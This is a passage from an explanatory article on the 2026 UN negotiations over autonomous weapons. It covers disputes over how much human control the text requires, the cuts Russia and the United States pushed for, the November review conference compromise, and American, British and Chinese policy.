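According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that whether a weapon falls under the elements depends on what it can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its maker sells it for surveillance. He also distinguished between a particular formation that staff have identified and a class such as "tanks", from which the weapon chooses its own target. Only choosing from a class is clearly autonomous target selection. A drone told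 to look for convoys therefore falls under the elements, but it may not if its operator has marked a particular convoy.

The text had already become weaker before the final day. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explained why he had removed a disputed paragraph. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened existing duties. Switzerland warned that it considered the remaining text the minimum and wanted it to keep clear prohibitions on some weapons and rules for the others.

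Russia and the United States then insisted on further cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the cuts included all references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

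That last deletion would matter most for the drone near the clinic. The deleted rule would have barred the drone from attacking after it lost its link unless someone had already reviewed this truck. Without that rule, a state can argue that a commander exercised enough judgement by choosing the area and type of target before launch.

The removal of "predictable" may matter less. It is hard to see how a commander could understand the anticipated effects of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, so treaty supporters can argue that the remaining words imply much the same thing. Other states will resist such readings. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant human control.

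### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 of the 128 members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

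The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

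Russia had set out its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It considers existing law fully applicable and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also claims, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. It could then count programming a target type before launch as control, even for drones without antennas like those sent to Zaporizhzhia.

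*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the conference, and lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the United States sought a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (in Ukrainian). The American delegation still opposed a binding treaty. It has long argued that existing law is sufficient, and in 2018 it told the expert group that automated targeting could reduce civilian casualties.

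Treaty supporters reply that existing law leaves too much undecided. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine that law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Austria and six other states wanted a treaty within a year. Campaigners fear that armies will come to depend on these weapons before any rules exist.

Supporters of a treaty have the better argument on questions with a yes-or-no answer. Current law doesn't state whether an autonomous weapon may target people, or whether someone must be able to stop it after launch. A treaty could settle both questions, and programmers could follow it. A treaty would be much less useful for setting a certainty threshold or defining "excessive" harm, because states would probably not agree on numbers.

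A treaty might also fail to bind the most powerful armies. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside this convention, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. A treaty made there could still guide weapon reviews and purchase contracts in the states that joined, but it would not restrict Russia's drones if Russia stayed out.

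### American policy

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department treats "appropriate" as flexible, and a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

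The directive requires developers to test a weapon against a realistic enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it would have to stop when its time ran out or it reached the boundary. While the drone was within those limits, the directive would not by itself protect the truck near the clinic.

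The targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 leaves room for more autonomy. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine warns that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

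A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Navy's Phalanx can do both, so the statement is accurate only if the official doesn't count Phalanx as AI. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

In early June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about the start of September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS, and there is no sign that it did so by early December, though it may have finished one without publishing it. The changes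 to look for in a revised directive would be to the senior review, the grounds for waiving it and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to field these systems. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January.

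Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the command was still only a concept in October and may need Congress to grant some of its planned budget and purchasing powers. The law firm adds that the office preparing the command can already influence testing priorities. That office could require enough trials before each purchase, but its task is to speed up delivery, and cuts have left the Pentagon's independent testers with fewer people to check the results.

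### Britain and China

Britain's policy since 2022 has been that weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. But in November, according to RBC-Ukraine, it opposed a binding treaty and favoured a voluntary agreement, as did France, Germany and Japan. The phrase "context-appropriate" leaves a programmer much to decide, because appropriate involvement might mean that a person approves each strike in a town but only chooses the area at sea.

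China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, RBC-Ukraine reports, but it has proposed only a narrow ban. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, adding a working stop command would make it acceptable, even if it chose every target itself.
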